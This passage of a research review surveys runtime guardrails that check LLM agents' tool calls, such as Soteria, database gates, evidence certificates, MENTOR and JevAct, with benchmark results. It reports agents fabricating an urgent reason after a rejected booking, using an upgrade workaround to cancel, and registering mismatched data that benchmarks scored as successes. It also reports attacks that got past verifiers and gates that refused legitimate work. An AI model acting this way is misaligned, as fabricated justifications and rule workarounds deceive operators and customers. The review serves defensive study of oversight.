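The SpecMonitor, an action gate from He and colleagues, checks each proposed call. It tests the tool's precondition, adds the call to the log of calls so far, and evaluates the relevant specifications on the extended log. Suppose the agent looks up RES123 and then immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor finds no earlier call to `No-Flown`, blocks the cancellation, and reports the missing call to the agent. The agent makes that call, which returns true, and can then cancel. When the monitor blocks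 a call, the agent can use the worklist to find an alternative that still leads to the end of the task.

The monitor also checks tool outputs. If an output contradicts the tool's postcondition, Soteria aborts the run, because the proof about the plan relied on that postcondition. A few specifications depend on the result of the call being checked, so the monitor can finish checking them only after the tool has run.

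Soteria also has a strict mode, in which the agent may make only the calls that the plan allows at its current state. He and colleagues illustrate the difference with a passenger who wants to cancel reservation RES123 and also asks about RES456. The strict mode blocks the harmless lookup of RES456 because the plan doesn't contain it, while the guided mode allows the lookup because it breaks no specification.

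Checking a whole plan has a clear advantage over a gate when a rule requires one action to follow another. For example, one specification requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate can block the write if an earlier step is missing, but it can't make the agent read the file afterwards. The verifier can reject a plan if any path through it ends without reading the written file back, and the monitor checks for unmet obligations when the task ends.

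### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on three sets of tasks. They took 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The other 43 came from Toolathlon, a set of 108 longer tasks across many applications, described in *The Tool Decathlon* (Li et al., 2026). The comparison included an agent with no guardrail, one whose calls a second language model reviewed (NeMo Guardrails), and two that used runtime monitors with written rules (AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts). A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking any specification.

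Soteria had no violations with any model on any of the three sets. The other methods completed at most 93% of tasks without a violation. This measure, which He and colleagues call conformance, says little on its own. AgentSpec with GPT-5.4-mini reached 93% on Toolathlon while succeeding at none of the tasks. The success rates are more informative:

| Model | Airline: Soteria / best alternative | Retail: Soteria / best alternative | Toolathlon: Soteria / best alternative |
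|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% / 50.0% | 35.1% / 20.2% | 11.6% / 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% / 36.0% | 45.6% / 38.6% | 16.3% / 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% / 30.0% | 56.1% / 31.6% | 9.3% / 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% / 56.0% | 90.4% / 46.5% | 18.6% / 11.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most from Soteria on the retail tasks, more because it completed the changes the tasks called for than because it broke fewer rules. Without a guardrail, it often collected all the necessary information and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one. In one such task, it looked up the customer, the order and the products, some of them repeatedly, and then gave up on an exchange it could have made. With Soteria, the plan told it which action to take and when, and it made the change every time.

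A better-configured agent might not need that help. He and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort, and Opus 4.6 without a guardrail completed 53.5% of the retail tasks, including those with violations. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail*, a public leaderboard, lists the same model at 91.9%, slightly above its score with Soteria. This comparison covers only task completion, because the leaderboard doesn't measure compliance with Soteria's specifications, but it suggests that much of the gain over the unguarded agent came from the low-effort setting.

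The table's results also come from a single attempt per task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini but, to save money, allowed only three planning retries. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. For this model, the plan may therefore add little to task success beyond what a rule-based monitor achieves, at least with few retries.

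Toolathlon remained hard for every method. When Li et al. published it, the best model succeeded at 38.6% of the full set. Opus 4.6 without a guardrail completed 13 of the 43 selected tasks, but only five without a violation. With Soteria, it completed eight, all without a violation. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the violations matter. Many Toolathlon specifications require precautions such as listing a folder before writing to it, and skipping one may do no harm in a given case.

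Soteria also costs more in conversations, because it draws up a new plan each time the customer replies. With Opus 4.6, the average cost of an airline task rose from $0.32 without a guardrail to $0.80 with Soteria. With GPT-5.4-mini, it rose from $0.03 to $0.125. On Toolathlon, where one plan covers the whole task, Soteria was cheaper than the unguarded agent for all four models. With Opus 4.6, the cost per task fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

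### What plan checking does alone

He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With plan verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
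| With the runtime monitor as well | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plans prevented only three violations for each model. Simply writing a plan made a larger difference for GPT-5.4-mini, which had 29 violations without one, but it didn't help Gemini, which had 25. Only the runtime monitor prevented every violation.

Most of the remaining violations probably came from the agent departing from a sound plan. GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations with verified plans and sub-plans, although nearly all its plans passed verification in the separate test of the library. Verification can show that the written steps are coherent, but in Soteria's guided mode the agent doesn't have to follow them. The strict mode would prevent such departures for fully verified plans, but it would also block calls like the lookup of RES456.

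The experiment did not test Soteria's monitor without a plan, which would have been a useful comparison. The monitor would presumably still have prevented the violations it recognises, but it is unclear how many tasks the agent would have completed. AgentSpec is the closest available comparison, since He and colleagues translated their specifications into its rule format. It still allowed 7 to 21 violations on the airline tasks, depending on the model, so its rules did not enforce everything that Soteria's do.

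### What the guarantee covers

He and colleagues say Soteria provides a "hard conformance guarantee" whatever the model or task. The monitor blocks the same violations that the evaluation counts, so a perfect score follows from the design as long as it works correctly. The guarantee's practical value depends on how well the specifications express what the organisation wants.

Some of the specifications are looser than the airline's written policy. Under the policy in *τ²-Bench*, a passenger with travel insurance can cancel if the insurance covers the reason, such as illness or bad weather. The specification requires only that the passenger have insurance, so an agent could cancel for an insured passenger who had changed plans, and Soteria would record no violation. The policy also sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the specifications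 accept either amount for both.

None of the 24 airline specifications includes one of the policy's most important rules, that the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer before changing a booking. He and colleagues set out to formalise the rules they could enforce on the record of tool calls, and the customer's yes isn't in that record because it is a message.

In other respects the specifications are stricter than the policy. The policy forbids cancelling after a segment has been flown but doesn't prescribe how to check, whereas the specifications require a call to `No-Flown`. He and colleagues appear to have added this tool, since *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, lists no airline tool like it. An agent that correctly worked out from the flight dates that the trip had not begun would still commit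 a violation by cancelling without that call. Some of the violations by the other methods may therefore be skipped steps in cancellations that the airline would have allowed. Lin and colleagues' ledger, by contrast, accepts equivalent evidence from different tools.

One of the paper's examples of a violation is open to dispute. GPT-5.4-mini, running without a guardrail, upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, because the airline lets passengers cancel business reservations. He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But the policy allows cabin changes on any reservation before the first flight, and the benchmark gave the agent full credit. No specification forbids the sequence either. If the agent had called `No-Flown` and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade, Soteria's monitor would apparently have let it cancel.

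Writing the specifications took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks and produced 98 formulas. A language model drafted them from the policy documents and tool descriptions, and He and colleagues then compared them with the policy clause by clause. When they audited the results, they still had to correct specifications that misstated the policy and add missing ones. The revised rules are presumably better, but an organisation using Soteria would have to find such mistakes in its own rules, perhaps after an agent had already acted on them.

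Other work suggests that drafts by language models need this much attention. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) extracted rules from the policies of the same airline and retail benchmark, and their software had to repair or reject 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones. One candidate turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded. Dantas and colleagues report that language models translating descriptions into a formal planning language got the meaning right only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time on one benchmark, though they rate the certainty of most figures in this field as very low.

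A program can detect a rule that makes every task impossible. A formula that is consistent and enforceable but slightly more lenient than the policy, like the one on insurance, is harder to detect, because the error is visible only when someone compares the formula with the original text.

The proof also assumes that the tool contracts are accurate. If `No-Flown` wrongly returned true for a passenger who had already flown, the plan would pass verification, the monitor would allow the cancellation, and the log would show no violation.

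## Checking each action just before it runs

A gate that checks one call at a time can work without a plan, which avoids the work of writing and verifying one. It can use only the proposed call and whatever else it can inspect, which may be the organisation's database, certificates for particular facts, the order of earlier calls or the conversation with the user. Each of these sources exposes different defects.

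*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language for writing such checks. Each rule combines a triggering event (such as a payment), conditions (such as an amount above a threshold) and an enforcement step (such as asking the user to confirm). Its developers knew of no earlier framework that systematically enforced customisable rules on language-model agents at runtime. Later designs, including Soteria, use it as a baseline.

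### Gates that read the database

Many business tools check only that a request is well formed. A cancellation tool may confirm that the reservation exists and then cancel it, even if the airline's policy forbids the cancellation. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls such tools policy-permissive. In its tests on the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, 78% of the agent's failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error. The agent could then tell the customer that nothing had gone wrong, and an operator reading the log would see nothing unusual.

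Their remedy is a set of small functions of the form

g(tool, arguments, state) → {allow, reject}

Here *state* means the current content of the database. The function calls no model and changes no data. Before a cancellation, for example, it reads the fare class, booking time, insurance and flown segments, and rejects the call if the airline's rules don't permit the cancellation. The agent receives the reason in place of the tool's result and can try something else. Three more gates check baggage charges, forbid changes to the number of passengers, and block writes to any record the agent hasn't read. If a gate's code crashes, the call goes ahead, so the design is fail-open.

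Reddy and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini five times on each of the 50 airline tasks. The four gates raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A replication with fifteen new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks solved in all five original runs rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something. On the other 24, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

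GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly weak model. With GPT-5.2, the same gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this result comes from five runs per task with no replication, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points. The stronger model still sometimes needed the gates, which rejected at least one call in 43 of 250 runs.

Because the gate reads the record itself, a user can't mislead it about what the record contains. In one task, the user lies about a booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 handled the task correctly in 16 of 16 runs with the gates, and in at most one of 16 without them.

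The gates added little where the tools already enforced the rules. The benchmark's retail tools reject forbidden changes with an error, and on eight retail tasks success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the gates, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a mistake in their code, which blocked corrected retries that the tool would have accepted. An organisation that controls its tools may therefore do better to build the rules into them.

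Most database gates don't check whether the agent has grounds for its action. The cancellation gate, for example, allows an unsupported cancellation if the reservation happens to be eligible. Only the read-before-write gate checks what the agent has seen.

### Why each gate needs an audit

Reddy and colleagues compared every blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution for the task and counted the block as correct if the solution also avoided that call. The comparison also covered a fifth candidate gate, on changes to basic-economy tickets, that they had left out of the final four.

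| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Precision | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. A mistake in deterministic code blocks the same legitimate request every time.

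The paper attributes almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate. The precision figures make that plausible, but the last column is weak support for it. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by only two points, while removing the passenger-count gate, which never blocked anything wrongly, raised it by four. These differences may well be noise. The audit covers only false blocks, so a gate with perfect precision could still miss many forbidden calls.

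Yu and colleagues, whose compiler turns written policies into gates, look for bad rules before deployment by replaying them over recorded runs of an agent that had no gate. A rule that would have refused most of the calls in successful runs is probably wrong. During development, they found a rule that refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in successful runs. The same condition worked well on another tool, so they removed the rule from the first tool and kept it on the second. In their final tests, the gate reduced the share of state-changing calls that violated the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail.

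Even a rule that matches the policy can block legitimate work. In a banking test, Yu and colleagues let the agent pay only recipients whom the user had named or who appeared in the account's history. The rule blocked every payment to an attacker's account. It also blocked payments the user had requested when the account number appeared only in the bill, because the gate could not tell a genuine bill from a forged one.

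An audit should also separate the written policy from stricter rules the designers add. *LEANGUARD* (2026) has 45 rules, drafted with automated help and corrected by hand, for the 43 tools in three domains of *τ²-Bench*. Two of the rules are stricter than the policy, and the evaluation separately counts the calls they stop.

### Actions that need certificates

Some agents act on what they see in screenshots, documents and web pages, and may have no database to check it against. An agent that misreads an invoice can pay the wrong company even if no one has attacked it. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes evidence-carrying agents, in which the model may suggest an action but its own statements never count as evidence for that action.

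Suppose the agent proposes to send an email. A schema for this type of action expands the call into the conditions, or predicates, that make it safe:

- trusted_recipient(*to*): the address comes from a trusted source
- user_intent(*body*): the content reflects what the user asked for
- attachment_allowed(*attachment*): the agent may send this file

Separate programs, called verifiers, then look for evidence in the page's code, in text recognised from the image, and in the description of the page that browsers provide for screen readers. A verifier that finds something issues a certificate, which records what was found, where, when and by which verifier, how confident the verifier is, and how far to trust the source. For example, a text-recognition verifier might certify with 93% confidence that a page contains the words "Pay Vendor A". It would label the source as untrusted, since anyone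 could have put those words on the page.

The gate compares the certificates with the schema. It allows the action if every predicate has a certificate with enough confidence and trust. If the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, the gate asks the user. It blocks the action if the evidence contradicts it or lacks a required source. This resembles the rule for supported actions in Lin and colleagues' Evidence Ledger, but the gate runs before the action and checks the source of each fact.

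Zhang and colleagues also bound the probability that an unsupported claim by the model turns a refusal, or a question to the user, into permission:

Pr(wrongly allowed) ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p

The first term is the probability that the schema omits a necessary predicate. The second is the probability that a fault in the software lets the action bypass the gate. The sum is over the unsupported predicates, and each of its terms is the probability that a verifier certifies that predicate by mistake. An operator can use the bound to decide what to measure, but it doesn't guarantee that any of these probabilities is small.

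The schema term can be large. When GPT-5.4 wrote schemas for 12 new tools, it recovered only 46% of the 50 predicates that experts had listed. Adversarial testing and an expert's review, which took less than a minute per tool, raised this to 100%. Attacks on the verifiers got past the gate 15% of the time at first, and in none of 1,700 attempts after four fixes. In another test, the attacker could remove or rename the metadata fields that the parser relied on, and 428 of 600 attempts succeeded.

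On 200 constructed tasks with all the verifiers running, the gate stopped all 140 unsafe actions and let the agent complete all 60 harmless tasks. When Zhang and colleagues consulted only one type of verifier, 40% of the attacks that relied on a false belief got through. In a smaller test with a live browser, the gate stopped all 85 unsafe actions, but the agent completed only 85.7% of the harmless tasks. The paper also reports no unsafe actions in a replay of 7,488 recorded tasks, but the replay tested only the gate's logic because it assumed that every certificate was correct.

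For comparison, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the proposed actions directly. It allowed 99% of the unsafe ones, and the best of four improved versions allowed 79%. These rates probably reflect this test more than model judges in general. With a different prompt, GPT-5.4 allowed none of 40 ordinary unsafe actions and 7 of 30 that the researchers designed to fool it.

### Rules about the order of calls

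Certificates establish facts about one action, but many procedures depend on a sequence of actions. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tracks the whole sequence for agents that follow written manuals. Its main example is a company's travel manual. An employee must check the distance before booking anything, may not fly less than 500 km, and may book business class only with an urgent reason and if no economy seat is available.

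Language models translate the manual into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For a trip from *x* to *y*, the rule about checking the distance becomes

¬(booked_train(x, y) ∨ booked_flight(x, y)) W checked_distance(x, y)

The operator W means "weak until", so the formula forbids both kinds of booking until the agent has checked the distance, and forever if it never does. The cities are part of the formula, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. An agent could satisfy this rule by doing nothing, so the specification also requires that a booking for the requested trip eventually succeeds. MENTOR calls a requirement like this an open duty until it is fulfilled.

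Software then turns the formulas into a two-player game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment chooses its result. Each position in the game represents what the rules still require. MENTOR analyses the game in advance. At each position, it marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule now or makes a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if it helps to fulfil an open duty. At the start of the travel task, making either booking or ending the task is unsafe, while checking the distance is progressing. Once the agent learns that the trip is 700 km, booking a flight becomes progressing.

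A gate needs to look ahead because a call that breaks no rule by itself can make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a shop requires a confirmation message for every refund and forbids messages after a case is closed. An agent that issues a refund and closes the case before sending the confirmation has not yet broken either rule, but it can no longer comply with both. A gate that checks the current call only against past events would let the agent close the case.

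A separate solver checks the arguments. If the agent tries to book business class without an urgent reason, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the same booking in economy. This constraint mattered because agents without MENTOR often invented an urgent reason after a business-class request was rejected. MENTOR accepts the reason only if it appears in the user's request. To check this, it uses a second language model, called the labeler, to convert the request and any free-text tool results into structured data, but the decision itself is deterministic.

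Anand and colleagues found a similar defect in a benchmark for patient registration. Agents looked up a patient's insurance and other details, then registered the patient with different values. The benchmark scored these runs as successes because its registration tool ignored its inputs and returned the correct stored result. Without a gate, 68% of the runs that Qwen3 "solved" had this mismatch, compared with none when it received MENTOR's feedback.

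The main results count a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all five runs:

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini: without / with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5: without / with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62% / 77% | 64% / 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (named after a video game) | 49% / 63% | 58% / 72% |
| Retail | 21% / 40% | 23% / 26% |
| Airline | 34% / 61% | 55% / 64% |

The standard errors are between five and eight points, so the gains for GPT-5.4 mini are more convincing than those for Haiku. Anand and colleagues also compared MENTOR with AgentSpec on four open-weight models, using their own translation method to write AgentSpec's rules. MENTOR's text feedback had a higher average single-run success rate in 14 of 16 comparisons. AgentSpec did slightly better in the other two, both with Qwen3.6, the strongest of the four models, on operations (84% against 79%) and retail (51% against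 49%). Part of MENTOR's advantage probably comes from suggesting a permitted call after each block, and a capable agent may need those suggestions less.

A deterministic gate depends on the accuracy of the data it receives. In one test, a Qwen3 agent solved 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks in all three runs when GPT-4.1 was the labeler, but only 2% when Qwen3.6 was, far fewer than without any gate. The translation of the manual may also be wrong, since a formula can agree with the generated test cases without capturing the rule. MENTOR also stops enforcing open duties after a set number of calls (25 in these tests) so that the agent can't get stuck forever.

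*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measured how much refusing wrong steps adds to telling an agent the state of its task. The agent, Qwen3-235B, worked through projects in which the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned finished ones again. Without extra reasoning at each turn, it completed 38% of the projects without an error. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, a direct instruction at every turn to 84%, and a gate that refused wrong steps to 98%. In one case, the agent repeated a step that the checklist showed as done. When the model reasoned before each turn, the difference between instructing and refusing was no longer significant.

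The same study applied a gate of this type to the airline tasks. Success rose from 39% to 54% for the 235-billion-parameter agent and didn't change for a smaller one that rarely broke the policy. On another benchmark, where the right action depended on recognising a cue in free text, the gate's judgement was often the problem. Enforcing it made the smaller agent perform worse than it did with no help.

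### Questions about the conversation

Some rules depend on free text, such as the airline's rule that the customer must give an explicit yes, which Soteria's specifications leave out. JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), handles such rules by dividing the work between code and a model.

Claude Opus 4.6 prepares both parts from the written policy. Python code computes whatever can be determined from the tool results, such as the hours since a booking, and yes/no questions cover the rest. For a cancellation, the questions include whether the customer requested it or only enquired about it, and whether the customer confirmed the details. A logical formula combines the answers, because the policy allows a cancellation on any one of several grounds.

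A separate model, Kev-27B, answers the questions. It outputs only a probability for each answer. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is at most 0.05. If Kev-27B gives a 10% probability that the customer confirmed the cancellation, the gate treats the confirmation as given.

Such a low threshold rarely blocks correct calls, but it misses many incorrect ones. On 260 labelled airline calls, Kev's answers flagged only 2 of the 159 correct calls and 32 of the 101 incorrect ones. Changing the threshold would not have caught all the others, because 42 of the incorrect calls violated nothing the questions check. The questions test compliance with the airline's policy, and an agent can follow that policy while booking something the customer didn't ask for.

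When JevAct flags a call, it discards the proposal and tells the agent what seems wrong. The agent may revise a state-changing call twice. If JevAct flags the first two proposals, it advises the agent to reply to the customer instead, but executes the third proposal without checking it. An agent that keeps proposing a forbidden cancellation can thus carry it out on the third attempt. JevAct therefore corrects actions rather than strictly refusing them, and its results shouldn't be read as evidence about refusal.

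JevAct helped most in the telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench*, in which the agent troubleshoots a customer's phone. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that only the customer can take some of the necessary steps, so the agent has to guide the customer through them. Agents often give up too early. Before the agent transfers the customer or says that nothing more can be done, JevAct compares the conversation with a checklist of troubleshooting steps and returns any still open. This check addresses the premature stopping that Lin and colleagues found in investigated non-action.

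All eight models improved on the telecom tasks. The share of tasks they solved in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 points, with Claude Opus 4.6 going from 39.5% to 80.7% and the stronger Opus 5.5 from 74.6% to 82.5%. The gain did not hold when gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4.1 as the simulated customer. The change was then −1.8 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

The airline results were mixed. Four of six models solved more tasks in all three runs, with GPT-4.1 rising from 36% to 46%, but gpt-oss-20b fell from 48% to 44% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 68% to 66%. The small changes mean little because there are 50 tasks, so each is worth two percentage points.

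A further airline test with GPT-4.1, using one run per task, separated the components:

| Check on state-changing calls | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Code and questions | 72.0% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Questions only | 57.1% |
| Every call flagged once, without checking it | 50.0% |

Code accounted for most of the improvement, as one might expect with a policy full of dates and amounts. Telling GPT-4.1 to reconsider helped only when the objection had some basis, but gpt-oss-120b improved as much from an automatic request to reconsider as from the full gate.

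### When outdated information justifies a block

A database gate reads the current record, but the record can still change between the check and the write. An obvious precaution is to block the action if anything has changed since the agent looked. Zheng, Long and colleagues tested whether this rule is too strict in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026).

In the study's example, an agent reads that a dataset snapshot has passed validation and proposes to promote it, or put it into use. The record is at version 17. Before the agent's write takes effect, another process changes something. The study compares three guards. One blocks the write after any change in the system, one blocks it if this record's version has changed, and one rechecks whether the conditions for promotion hold.

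| Change before the write | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation now fails; version 18 | Block | Block | Block |
| Audit entry added; version 18 | Block | Block | Allow |
| Unrelated note written; still version 17 | Block | Allow | Allow |

Zheng and colleagues ran 16 such operations on a real database. When a change was harmless, the any-change guard blocked 100% of the actions, the version guard 80% and the condition guard none. None of the three guards let an unsafe write through under the conditions they covered. Outdated information alone is therefore a poor reason to block an action, if someone can state which facts the action depends on.

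The version guard has an advantage when the list of facts is incomplete. The study included five hazards that the listed conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that had expired since the agent read it. The condition guard missed all five, while the version guard stopped the three that changed the record's version number. It missed the other two because they involved changes in other tables, for example when a new job began to use a file that the agent was about to delete.

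The study also tested a check that runs separately from the write, as many gates do. When the experimenters placed the change between the check and the write, unsafe writes occurred in 45.5% of cases, no better than with no check. With randomly timed changes, the figure was at most 0.2%. The risk is thus small in ordinary use, but eliminating it requires the database to test the condition as part of the write.

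The version guard also needs a reliable record of which version the agent saw. When the guard used the version number that the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, because some models gave a wrong number that happened to match the changed record. When the software recorded the number itself, no decisions led to an unsafe write. The test used small models, and larger ones may copy the number more reliably, but an operator gains nothing by relying on the model for it.

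### Which defects each design catches

All of these designs can reject a call with an invalid form. They differ on the other four defects:

| Design | Missing evidence | Wrong object | Contradiction or wrong order | Stale evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database gates | Only with a read-before-write rule | Only if the action is forbidden for that object | Conflicts with the database | Yes, except for changes after the check |
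| Evidence-carrying agents | Yes, for predicates in the schema | Yes, if the schema ties the evidence to the object | Conflicting evidence, but not the order of calls | Not by default; certificates carry a time, but the gate doesn't test it |
| MENTOR | Yes, if a rule requires the earlier call | Yes, if the rule names the object | Yes, including unfinished duties | Only if a rule limits the age of a result |
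| JevAct | Often missed, because of the low threshold | Partly, through questions about the arguments | Partly, through questions about earlier steps | No, because it relies on earlier results |
| Commit guards | No | No | Only conflicts with the listed conditions | Yes |

In the earlier example, a customer complains about order 4417, but the agent is about to refund charge B, which belongs to order 4471. A commit guard would allow the refund, because nothing has changed. A database gate would allow it too, unless the shop stores the complaint's order number where the gate can read it. MENTOR could block the refund if its labeler extracted the number from the complaint and a constraint required the two order numbers to match. An evidence-carrying agent would need a predicate that links the charge to the complaint. JevAct could check whether the charge belongs to the order the customer named,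 but it would flag the refund only if Kev was at least 95% confident that it didn't. Even then, the agent could still issue the refund on its third attempt.

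## Urgent requests whose meaning is unclear

The gates described so far compare an action with records, rules or a conversation. Sometimes, though, the request is too unclear to determine the right action. The agent can ask the sender what they meant, but an urgent request may leave little time for that.

### Urgency and clarity

Urgency is the cost of delay. Clarity means knowing the target of an action, whether one has the authority to take it, and what would count as success. A request can have either without the other, as these messages to the online shop's agent illustrate:

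| | Clear | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | "Cancel my order 4417 before the courier collects it at noon." | "Cancel the Hartley order before the courier comes." Two customers named Hartley have orders going out today. |
| Not urgent | "Refund charge B by the end of the month." A manager has approved the refund. | "Tidy up the old customer accounts when you have time." Nobody has said which accounts are old, or whether to delete them. |

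The agent can carry out the two clear requests, and it can ask about the old accounts with almost no downside. The Hartley order is harder because the courier may arrive before the agent gets an answer.

### Whether to ask first

A simple rule illustrates the choice. Let *p* be the chance that the agent has understood the request correctly, *L* the loss if it has not, and *D* the cost of waiting for an answer. Acting at once has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Asking first costs D, assuming that someone gives the right answer. The agent should therefore act without asking only if

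(1 − p)L < D

Suppose the agent is 90% sure which Hartley order the manager means, and cancelling the wrong one would cost the shop a $50,000 contract. The expected loss from acting is 0.1 × $50,000 = $5,000. If waiting would cost only a $200 fee to recall the parcel, the agent should ask, since it would need to be more than 99.6% sure to act. If the goods are perishable and the shop would lose $10,000 by shipping them, the agent should act, since it only needs to be more than 80% sure.

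The value of p has to be the probability that the agent is right about the target, the authority and the meaning of success all at once. If the agent is 97% sure of each and the doubts are independent, p is only about 0.91.

The courier's arrival raises D but doesn't change p, because it doesn't show which Hartley the manager means. An urgent tone alone, such as a message in capital letters, is no reason to change either value, since it doesn't make the courier come sooner or identify the order.

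Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a more elaborate version of this comparison, which weighs the expected benefit of a question against the effort it demands of the user. Across four domains, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds that an action can also produce information, because the user may correct it and the agent can then act again. In the simple rule, a correctable action has a smaller L.

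The hardest number to obtain is p. *The Hardest Thing to Teach an Autonomous Agent*, a practitioner's essay, objects to using a model's stated confidence because it combines what the model doesn't know, what may change in the world, and side effects the model can't observe. It suggests looking for assumptions that would make the action unsafe if false.

### Withholding an action until every name is resolved

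An entity-binding gate checks only whether the target of a request is clear. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "email Alex about the launch" in a company with several people called Alex. An agent can choose the right tool, fill in a valid address and still email the wrong person.

Their gate starts from a list of the objects each tool needs. An email needs a recipient, for instance, and may also involve a thread or an attachment. For each name in the request, the gate collects the plausible candidates and gives each a score *s* between 0 and 1. It considers the name resolved only if the best candidate passes two tests:

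s(best) > τ and s(best) − s(second) > δ

The threshold τ rules out weak matches, and the margin δ rules out near ties. With illustrative values of τ = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, two Hartley orders scoring 0.90 and 0.85 would fail the margin test. The gate would then hold the cancellation and ask a question that mentions how the two orders differ.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri compared six methods on 60 office tasks with five models, for a total of 1,800 runs. Every method chose the right tool in every run. The four methods without a gate acted on the wrong object in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs, while the two with a gate never did. But task success was at least 74.0% without a gate, compared with 31.7% with the basic gate and 26.0% with the version that also had to record evidence for each match.

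The comparison slightly favors the gates, because the other methods could not ask and had to act even on tasks with no identifiable target, where any action counted as an error. The paper reports that the gates never asked unnecessarily, but it measured this only on tasks with a single plausible candidate. The difference between its two success measures implies that only five of the 60 tasks were impossible to resolve from the records. The basic gate therefore deferred in about 60% of all runs even though the records were enough to identify the right target.

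Whether that is too cautious depends on the stakes. The basic gate deferred in 68.3% of runs, while an agent without a gate chose the wrong target in 26.0%, so the gate deferred roughly 2.6 times for each error it avoided. By the simple rule, the gate is worthwhile if a wrong action does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a delay. Deleting the wrong document easily meets that condition, but opening the wrong one probably doesn't. Yet the gate's formula uses the same threshold for both actions and has no term for urgency.

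The tested version also judged candidates by prompting the model to compare them, not by using a calibrated score. Its refusals could therefore change with the model, and it may confidently resolve a name incorrectly.

### Do agents ask?

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred information in 48 computer tasks to see what agents would do. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, each in four harnesses, with three runs per version of each task, for 20,160 runs in total. The missing information concerned the goal (what to deliver), the context (which objects and sources to use) or the constraints (what the agent may do). These correspond roughly to success, target and authority.

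| Information left out | Task completed | Constraints respected | Both | Estimated gain in "both" if agents' questions got answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | +24.1 points |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | +9.6 points |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | +3.2 points |

Agents without a goal usually failed to finish. Agents that weren't told the constraints finished as often as ever, but unknowingly broke almost all of those constraints. Missing authority is easy to overlook because, unlike a missing goal, it doesn't stop the work.

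Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated the last column by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. The gain for constraints is tiny because agents seldom asked about them, in roughly one run in twenty judging from the figures. Across all the incomplete versions, agents asked on average in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. An organisation therefore can't count on an agent to ask whether it is allowed to do something, and has good reason to put such limits in a gate.

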